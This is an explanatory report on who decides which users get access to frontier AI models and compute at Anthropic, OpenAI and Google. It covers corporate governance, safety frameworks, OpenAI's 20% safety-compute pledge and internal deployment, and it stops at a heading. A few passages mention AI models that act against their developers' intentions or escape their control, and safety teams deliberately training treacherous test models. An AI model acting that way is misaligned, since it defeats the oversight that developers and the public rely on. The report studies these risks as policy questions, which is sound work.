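# Who decides whether frontier AI models serve public accountability, and how companies justify their deployment priorities

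## What is being decided, and what does it mean to account for it?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A few companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each makes allocation decisions about who may use its models, when, for what work and with how much computing power, or compute. Companies explain some of these decisions in public, and governments increasingly take part in them. Some would-be users, such as audit offices, parliaments and newspapers, have the job of checking power, so the decisions also affect how well a society can watch those who govern it.

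In an invented case, a national audit office wants to examine 40,000 contracts between ministries and private suppliers for rigged bids, and for large contracts that officials have split into pieces just small enough to avoid a public tender. The office asks an AI company for access to a model that only selected organisations can use so far. The company has room for one more partner that quarter and chooses a bank that wants to find weaknesses in its own software. Some weeks later, the company announces the partnership in a blog post and says it puts the most socially beneficial uses first. It does not mention the audit office.

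It may be that nobody here acted badly. A break-in at the bank would hurt the several million people who keep their savings there. But the auditors have no way to find out whether anyone weighed the bank's claim against theirs.

### Four things a company can give

"Access" in the invented case covers permission to use the model, compute to run it, help from the company's staff, and the chance to use the model before others can. The company could grant any one of these and hold back the rest.

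Permission to use a model is usually tied to a purpose. When Anthropic gave outside organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted them to cybersecurity work, according to its *System Card* (2026). An audit office with that permission could have searched its own network for flaws but could not have used the model to read contracts. Permission also varies in how much it allows. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI vets defensive security specialists and then loosens the filters that would otherwise refuse some of their requests, so two customers using the same model can get different answers.

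Compute is a separate matter, even with a model that anyone may download. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) showed that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even in a slimmed-down format, took at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. When the company hosts the model itself, the customer typically pays by the token, a fragment of a word. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists a starting price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If the average contract in the invented case ran to 50,000 tokens, reading all of them once would cost $16,000 at that price, which most national audit offices could afford. But hunting for collusion means comparing contracts, and a system that read the whole file fifty times would cost $800,000 for reading alone. A company short of chips can also cap a customer's use, whatever the customer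 is willing to pay.

Help from staff is harder to document. Someone has to connect the model to the contracts database, test it on old cases where the auditors already know the answer, and work out why it keeps flagging honest suppliers. A large bank probably has engineers for this, but an audit office may not. The nearest evidence comes from universities. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compared the published terms of ten schemes that give academics frontier models or compute. Six gave credits, which are prepaid use, two gave user accounts, one allocated compute directly, and one offered a mixture. None of the terms list staff time as a unit of grant.

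Lavinda also followed one award, a workspace for 25 users at an American university that required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after the request for review, the only response was an automated ticket. This single case, in which Lavinda was the applicant, is weak evidence of how common such delays are, but it shows that a provider can count a workspace as awarded before the intended team is cleared to use it. Seven of the ten schemes reported no measure of use or results. Likewise, when a company announces that it has "given access" to some number of public bodies, those bodies may be using its models heavily or hardly at all.

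The value of early access depends on what the model is used for. A bank with early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair its systems before criminals get the model, and most of the benefit comes from that head start. Auditors can often wait a few months without losing much, unless parliament votes on the accounts in the meantime.

### The stages of release

A new frontier model often passes through three stages. The first is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The second is restricted release, in which the company opens the model to outside organisations it chooses. The third is general release, which opens the model to the public, usually for a fee and under terms of use. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six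 finer levels, from fully closed to fully open. The most open levels, where outsiders can download the model itself, matter less here because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models on computers they control.

Mythos shows how long the stages can last. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal safety review. On 7 April the company announced that it would not release the model generally, but would share it with a limited set of partners through Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public got access on 9 June to Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. For six weeks, only Anthropic and outside testers had access to this level of capability, and for another nine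 Anthropic shared it only with chosen partners.

Each stage of deployment favours certain users. Internal deployment favours the company's own staff and their projects. A restricted release favours applicants who fit the company's categories. Mythos 5.2, the current version, is open to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, so an auditor who reads contracts would not fit either category. Even general release favours customers who have money, engineers and a task that the safeguards don't block.

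Organizations outside a restricted category do not always lose the capability. Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes the gap between their test results to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. Reading procurement contracts should rarely trigger safeguards aimed at hacking and biology, so a real audit office could buy Fable 5.2 today and lose little. The invented office is worse off because its model has no public version yet. Real auditors were in the same position during the nine weeks before Fable 5 was released.

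Companies mostly justify restricted release by the danger of the model, which is a respectable argument. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that access should be narrower and more conditional the more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful a system is. For frontier systems, that means access for vetted organisations and purposes. This principle can explain why few users get access but not how they were chosen, since the bank and the audit office might both pass the vetting. Anthropic also had some freedom over whether to restrict access at all, because its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, according to a footnote in its system card.

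A company that admits some applicants before others sets an order of priority, even if some of its staff dislike the idea that they are choosing. An OpenAI researcher told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Yet OpenAI began the rollout of the tools with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and promised broader availability over time.

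### What accounting for a choice involves

People stretch the word "accountability" to cover openness, good behaviour and efficiency. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be an institution, such as a parliament, court or audit office, or a single person, such as a minister or journalist.

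Bovens breaks the definition into elements, and the invented company's blog post lacks most of them.

| Element | What the blog post provides |
|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | The company is the actor. It wrote for the public at large, so there is no particular forum. |
| A duty | None. The company could have kept quiet. |
| Explanation and justification | A general aim, with no reason for preferring the bank. |
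| The actor's conduct | Half of it: the bank's admission, without the audit office's refusal. |
| Questions | Anyone may ask, and the company need not reply. |
| Judgement | Readers may form opinions. No body has the task of assessing the choice. |
| Possible consequences | Bad publicity, if the refusal becomes known. |

A defender of the company could object that this is too strict, since Bovens allows that a duty can be informal or even self-imposed, and counts bad publicity as a consequence. A reporter who questioned the company about the audit office and printed the answer would supply much of what the blog post lacks. But the reporter would first have to know about the refusal. Bovens therefore treats transparency as a precondition of accountability rather than accountability itself, because published information helps only if some forum scrutinises it.

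Real documents can be much better than the invented post. The Mythos Preview system card gives dates, reasons and the awkward footnote about the safety framework. An outsider can learn far less from the June launch announcement, which described Anthropic's goal of bringing advanced AI to "as many users as possible", as quickly and safely as it could. But neither document gave rejected applicants a right to ask why another organisation came first.

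A deeper objection is that Bovens was writing about the European Union and officials who exercise public authority. Voters delegate power to parliaments, parliaments to ministers and ministers to civil servants, and each can demand an account from the next. Voters have delegated nothing to AI companies, and private firms ordinarily choose their customers without explaining why. The definition can still apply to these companies, because Bovens does not require the forum to have appointed the actor. Courts hold people to account under laws without having given them their jobs, and a legislature could create a similar duty for AI companies. The definition cannot settle whether it should, which is a political question. The best argument in favour probably comes from what Bovens calls the constitutional perspective, in which accountability exists to stop power from concentrating and going unchecked.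 That concern plainly applies if a company can decide whether auditors or the people they audit get the stronger tool.

Accountability in this sense also concerns decisions already made, so it may not be what the audit office wants most. A full and honest explanation of why it was not selected might help the office less than either control, such as a law requiring the company to serve public auditors, or participation, such as an invitation to help write the selection criteria.

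The phrase "public accountability" therefore has two senses that are easily confused. It can mean that auditors, legislators or reporters use the model to check those who hold power, or that the company itself must answer for its choices. In the invented case, the audit office is a forum to which the ministries answer, but it is only an applicant to the company. A company could give its best model free to every audit office and answer to nobody for that decision. It could also serve only banks and defend that choice before a parliamentary committee with the power to penalise it. Supplying watchdogs might even weaken the company's own accountability, if they come to depend on its goodwill for their tools and grow reluctant to criticise it.

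### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Over the second half of 2026, restricted release became common practice at the leading companies, usually with cybersecurity specialists getting access first. In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, though the company has since released it. Days after announcing the delay, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of an older model (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). Google first showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, led a widely used index of model capability when Google announced it in late October, but only selected cybersecurity experts could use it at the time (Park, *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks,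 But You Can't Use It*, 2026).

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. The article is based on more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed. Anonymous insiders can exaggerate, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. People inside both companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal deployment only. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

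Some of those sources favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and letting outsiders benefit through finished products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. An audit office could not then apply for access to those models. It would depend on a company deciding that checking public contracts was worth building a product for.

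## Who inside an AI company has the power to decide?

An audit office that depends on a company's goodwill needs to know who in the company decides whether to cooperate. In a conventional company, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints and oversees a chief executive, and executives and their staff decide what to sell and to whom. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all give their boards and executives these roles, but they differ in who has power over the board. A trust picks most of Anthropic's directors and a charitable foundation controls OpenAI, while Google has neither arrangement.

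### What a public benefit corporation has to weigh

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters require directors to weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed to sell shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

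This duty matters most when profit and public benefit conflict. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. By the same logic, Anthropic's directors could turn down a bank that offered ten times what an audit office could pay.

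They could also take the bank's money. Protecting people's savings and catching rigged contracts both plausibly benefit humanity, and the charter does not rank one above the other. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. When Anthropic introduced its trust, it conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the corporate form permits directors to balance these interests but does not make them directly accountable to the wider public.

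### Anthropic's trust, founders and managers

The Long-Term Benefit Trust was Anthropic's attempt at a remedy. It has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Their main power comes from a special class of shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that these shares let the trustees elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. According to Anthropic, the Trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, which by then had seven members.

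The Trust's majority soon lapsed, because one of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). That left three directors whom the Trust had elected and three whom it had not, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie. For more than four months, Amodei therefore needed the support of only two other directors to prevail over all three the Trust had elected, although those three need not vote as a bloc and the trustees could have filled the seat.

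Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). For the offering, the company designed a share structure that gives its seven co-founders a second centre of control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of share.

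| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One vote per share, but together never more than 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | The co-founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of the general vote, which also elects the directors the Trust does not choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors |
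| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The Trust and the founders can therefore choose the whole board between them, and investors cannot outvote the founders however many shares they buy. If most of the founders cannot agree, the votes of their special share are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The special share disappears once the number of founders in the joint company has been below three for 90 days.

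The Trust has no such expiry date, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. Outside shareholders can do little to defend it, because they can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). With the company worth $1.5 trillion, a stake of that size would probably cost tens of billions of dollars or more.

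Anthropic's executives and staff decide how to deploy and price its models. The trustees give advice and choose directors, who supervise management. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

According to Sharma, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether a model could help cyberattackers before each release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final judgement on whether the risk assessment and the resulting plan are adequate. The Trust has a direct say in one situation. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its systems add little to the risk that other companies' systems already pose, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report.

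That comes close to a veto, though it concerns danger rather than deployment priorities. According to loops, the Trust is also entitled to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. An audit office's application would be unlikely to reach the trustees by either route.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, two directors made up the board's safety and risk committee in October: Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The Trust elected both, which gives the committee some distance from management. The committee that nominates directors is closer to management. Stock exchange rules require most listed companies to have an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust, which was supposed to check the founders, controls most board seats. The company used the exemption to put its president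 and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

Until recently, outsiders could not read the terms on which the Trust operates. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described them as undisclosed on 22 October. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its share-offering documents. Outsiders can now read what the trustees may do, but they still cannot learn whether the trustees have ever discussed who should get a model first. According to loops, the Trust has no obligation to make public filings of its own.

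### OpenAI's foundation and its two boards

OpenAI began as a non-profit, later created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, had the power to contest the change. OpenAI settled the matter in California by signing a memorandum of understanding with Attorney General Rob Bonta.

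Under the memorandum, the original non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

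This rule is stricter than the balancing Anthropic's directors do, but it does not cover most allocation decisions. OpenAI's directors would have to disregard profit if the company judged a model too dangerous for anyone outside it to use. But if they judged the model safe enough for both a bank and an audit office, the choice between the two would normally be commercial, and they could consider what each would pay.

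The Foundation's control also depends on who sits on its board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy scorecard by campaigners who had already complained to Bonta about the arrangement, counts 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Under the memorandum, the Foundation had a year to add a director who did not serve on both boards. It met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline by appointing Christiano on 9 September 2026. Two finance executives had joined both boards in July.

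According to the scorecard, OpenAI met the minimum requirements for non-profit control "but not the intent". The scorecard is plainly hostile to the company, but the overlap between the two boards supports its concern. If the Foundation's board voted on whether to replace the company's directors over a deployment, nine of the 11 people voting would also sit on the company's board.

Separate boards have a drawback too, because outside directors rely on management for information. OpenAI's non-profit board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter, according to Helen Toner, who was then a director. A year later, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It had the legal authority to do so, but staff and investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Directors who work closely with the company may hear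 about a release in time to object, but they may be less willing to do so.

The scorecard also lists business ties that could affect who gets favourable treatment. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners". Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras, a chip company that won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. These facts come from documents that the court ordered the parties to hand over in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. They don't show that anyone steered a contract or a partnership. But an applicant who lost out to Sierra would have reason to ask who took part in the decision, and the memorandum gives applicants no right to an answer.

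Below the boards, authority rests with the chief executive. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on deployment. According to the scorecard, OpenAI has also dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including its preparedness team, although the source for that count is a careers website. With fewer safety specialists, a part-time board committee would depend more on the managers whose decisions it reviews.

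### Google's ordinary corporate chain

Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is a conventional for-profit corporation. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. They can therefore choose the board, which can replace the chief executive. No trust or foundation has formal authority over the company's decisions.

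Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but the law gives nobody the task of holding Alphabet's directors to it. Google's earlier motto, "Don't Be Evil", was not legally binding either, according to ABC News, although the company included it in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering.

Executives can still submit their decisions to internal review. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, plans for models that reach a danger threshold go to corporate bodies such as its Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Safety Council. Such a council can probably delay a release, but the company chooses its members and can replace them. Google does not routinely publish the council's deliberations, so a rejected applicant would know less about who decides at Google than at either rival.

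This simplicity makes it easier to tell who is responsible. If Google gives banks access to its newest model before auditors, responsibility lies with its executives and, above them, the board and the controlling shareholders. At Anthropic or OpenAI, managers could say that responsibility lies with a trust or foundation, even though it never saw the auditors' application.

### What the safety frameworks decide

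A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold. It is usually the most detailed public account of how the company decides on a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. It identifies nine recurring elements, including danger thresholds, security against theft, the timing of tests and conditions for halting deployment. None of the nine concerns which users or purposes should come first.

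All three companies based their rules on what a model could do. Anthropic defined capabilities that would call for stronger protection and specified the safeguards required for each. OpenAI committed not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It also required safeguards during development for models at the "Critical" level. Google DeepMind set "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, for models that speed up AI research, and for models that might act against their developers' intentions.

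All of this concerns whether a company may deploy a model, and with what protections. The frameworks also cover who may use it, because restricting access reduces risk. METR's category of deployment safeguards includes measures that keep unauthorised people away from dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's 2025 policy also allowed the company to set criteria for giving trusted users a version with weaker safeguards. With rules like these, a company can explain why it gave access to a hospital's security team but not to an anonymous hacker.

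Once the bank and the audit office have both passed the vetting, the company can rank them by revenue, public benefit, ease of installation or the order in which they contacted it. Anthropic has revised its policy since METR's comparison, and the newer process that Sharma describes tests whether the company has assessed risk adequately and has a sound plan. Because this is still a safety test, a company could comply with it fully and always put banks ahead of auditors.

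Companies wrote the frameworks to prevent catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons. A rule that put hospitals before advertisers would be out of place in them, so it would be unfair to treat its absence as a failure.

### Do the structures change what companies do?

If unusual corporate structures made a difference, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave differently when profit and mission conflict. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, examines this in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the concentration of power in a few technology companies. She compares Alphabet's conventional structure, OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a capped-profit company and then to a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic's combination of a public benefit corporation with a trust. She then assesses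 the companies' practices and considers ways to enforce their missions.

Lévesque concludes that all three follow the market in the end, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She traces this to the cost of AI, since companies that must keep raising money to train and run their models have to satisfy their funders, regardless of their charters. OpenAI's history fits her account well. The company loosened the limits on what investors could earn as its need for capital grew, although the attorneys general kept the Foundation formally in charge.

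Her argument is harder to apply to Anthropic. The company argues that its structure shields managers from the pressure she describes, because public shareholders cannot vote the founders out for delaying a product. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which should weaken their financial motive, though the rest would still be an enormous fortune.

Anthropic also has money to spare. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Sharma proposes that boards test whether their companies could afford to delay a launch by 90 days. Losing a whole quarter's revenue would cost Anthropic about an eighth of its cash, and a delay would cost less than that because older models would go on selling. But Anthropic has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate, and will need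 a great deal of revenue to pay for it.

However, protection from investors allows the founders to serve audit offices at a loss but does not oblige them to. They could equally serve whichever customers they happened to admire, and the public would have no more say than the shareholders.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview and OpenAI's decision to delay Astra count against Lévesque's sweeping conclusion, because they show that managers sometimes accept less revenue in the short run. Neither case cleanly separates mission from profit, though, since the delays may also have served the companies' commercial interests. A disaster would have been expensive, and a reputation for caution attracts customers.

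There seems to be no public record of Anthropic's Trust, OpenAI's Foundation or a board safety committee changing who received a model, or when. They may have done so privately. A committee with a credible power to stop a release might also rarely need to use it, because managers would fix problems before they reached the committee. Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that his safety committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company had put certain safeguards in place. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, citing confidentiality.

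## How are computing power and unreleased models divided among uses?

A safety committee can ask to see a release before it happens. But managers make many other allocation decisions when they divide the company's chips among its teams, and they seldom announce those. They could therefore commit chips to other uses before an audit office has applied for any.

### What competes for the chips

The best-known use of compute is the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Before that run, researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models the company never releases, as Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The company also needs compute for inference, or running the finished model to answer users.

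Safety research and public-interest work need the same chips. A safety team that wants to know whether its tests would catch a treacherous model may have to train one on purpose. If a company let an audit office use a model free or at a discount, it would mostly be giving away the computing power needed to run it.

One use displaces another because a company's stock of chips is nearly fixed in the short run. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies and can rent more, but new capacity costs money and takes time. Until it arrives, a chip running an experiment cannot serve a customer, and the company gives up whatever it would have earned or learned by using the chip for something else. Customers pay at once and training may lead to a better product later, while safety researchers and auditors have less to offer a manager who is short of chips.

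Giving computing power to one use does not always take an equal amount from another. Customers' demand rises and falls over the day, and chips reserved for experiments stand idle while researchers fix failed jobs. Some work that isn't urgent, such as auditing last year's contracts, could probably run during those gaps.

### What outsiders can estimate

OpenAI's split is the best documented. Journalists reported figures that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was an accounting charge that spread the cost over "multiple years". The research group Epoch AI assumed two years, which put actual research spending at $2 billion. On that basis, research and development (R&D), including training, took about $5 billion in 2024, nearly three-quarters of the total.

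R&D would still have taken 69% without the accounting adjustment. But the investor figures included a forecast for the last quarter and presumably left out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Including that spending would raise the share for inference.

Final training runs accounted for a small part of OpenAI's R&D spending. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the run for GPT-4.5, the largest model of the period, by multiplying the estimated number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly rent. Final runs for all the released models, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million, a tenth of R&D spending. Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute when they listed their shares. Final runs took about 23% of that compute at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. At all three companies, most R&D compute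 went to work that produced no released model for outsiders to examine.

By 2025, OpenAI was dividing its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Extra training can reduce the compute needed to run a model at the same quality. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues on theoretical grounds that a company should devote comparable amounts of compute to training and inference if it can trade one against the other.

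That theory includes only two uses, and the estimates don't list safety research or public-interest work separately. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figures whether either takes 5% of OpenAI's compute or 0.05%.

Outsiders know less about the other companies. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time, which it gave as electrical power. Epoch AI converts this into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed the mix Nvidia was selling. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google also needs chips for its cloud customers and other services. Epoch AI is unsure whether the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta use even half of their parent companies'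 compute.

The totals are rough, but they suggest that a company could hardly cite a lack of chips to refuse a single request from the hypothetical audit office. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $95,000 a minute. The office's biggest job, at $800,000, would equal less than nine minutes of that spending. A company could more plausibly worry that a thousand other public bodies would ask for the same, which would take 1.6% of the budget.

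### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a specific share of its compute to safety research. It set up the Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. OpenAI called the team its chief bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it did not clearly promise the whole 20% to Superalignment.

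The words "to date" limited the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but they were easy to miss. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of a growing total. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

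Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article (Kahn, 2024), reported that OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter and that researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budgets. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its budget never came close to the promised 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

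All of these sources were anonymous, but Leike complained about compute under his own name, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then lost his own influence. Another said it had existed from the start. The sources also said that Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over chips. If so, the team's compute depended more on his influence than on the published percentage.

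Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike, but by Kahn's account they did not address the 20%. They thanked him, said the company must keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model", and favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. That research strategy is defensible and might need less compute.

### Twenty per cent of what?

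One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year adding up to 20%. The difference is large, and it widens as a company's compute grows. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute when it makes such a promise, and its compute triples every year.

| What the promise means | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year | Share of all four years' compute |
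|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5 units a year, 20 in all | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20% of each year's fleet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Safety researchers would get forty times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. OpenAI's wording suggests one of the first two rows, but a newspaper reader might well have assumed the third.

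Tripling is a realistic assumption. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more computation with the same power, so a fixed allowance's share of the total shrinks faster when measured in computation than in power. By Epoch AI's estimates, a fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 was equivalent to about 20,600 H100 chips. That would have been 5.3% of OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025. These percentages are only a guide to what OpenAI promised, because it made the promise some months earlier and may have included chips it had ordered but not yet received.

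Kahn's source said OpenAI could also have provided 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On that reading, OpenAI had not broken its promise when it disbanded the team, and nobody could have shown a breach before 2027.

In August 2024, Altman restated the commitment on X as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. The new wording left out "secured to date", which could make the promise much bigger, but it also counted every team's safety work, which could make the promise much easier to keep. The 2023 announcement had treated Superalignment as an addition to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests counts as a safety effort, a company might reach 20% without reallocating any computing power.

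OpenAI has since promised 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, as described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). An outsider could in principle count the accounts, but the count would not show how much compute each person may use.

### Who can see and approve internal use

A company also has to decide which of its own people may use an unreleased model, and for what. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025, Stix and colleagues acknowledged a "significant information gap" about how companies organised internal deployment. They had no public evidence on whether companies used such models with thorough checks or hardly any.

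Stix and colleagues expected the gap to matter more over time because companies would want to use their models for AI research. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable staff in an AI company. A model that can do part of their job helps to build a better model, which can do more of it, so the leading company can extend its lead. Selling the model would let competitors use it too. Stix and colleagues therefore predicted that companies might reduce outside access, and that some models might never be used outside the companies that built them.

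The first proposal on access is a written internal usage policy. It would set out who may use a highly advanced model and under what conditions, with the level of access depending on need and possibly security clearance. An Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions and enforce the policy through technical monitoring and human review. The company would also write a system card before internal use began and share it with selected staff and government agencies. In return, the government might help with energy supplies and security.

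Stix and colleagues were concerned with models escaping their developers' control and companies gathering unchecked power, not with getting auditors access. But a usage policy of this kind would have to define need, and someone would have to decide whether checking public contracts counted. The records kept for the board would also show how a model's time was divided between AI research and everything else, which the public estimates cannot show.

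The plan's weakness is that it relies on the companies. Stix and colleagues addressed their recommendations to these companies but left open whether others should intervene later, and existing law has gaps in this area. An oversight board that managers appoint and inform could end up in much the same position as OpenAI's safety committee.

### Unreleased models and famous problems

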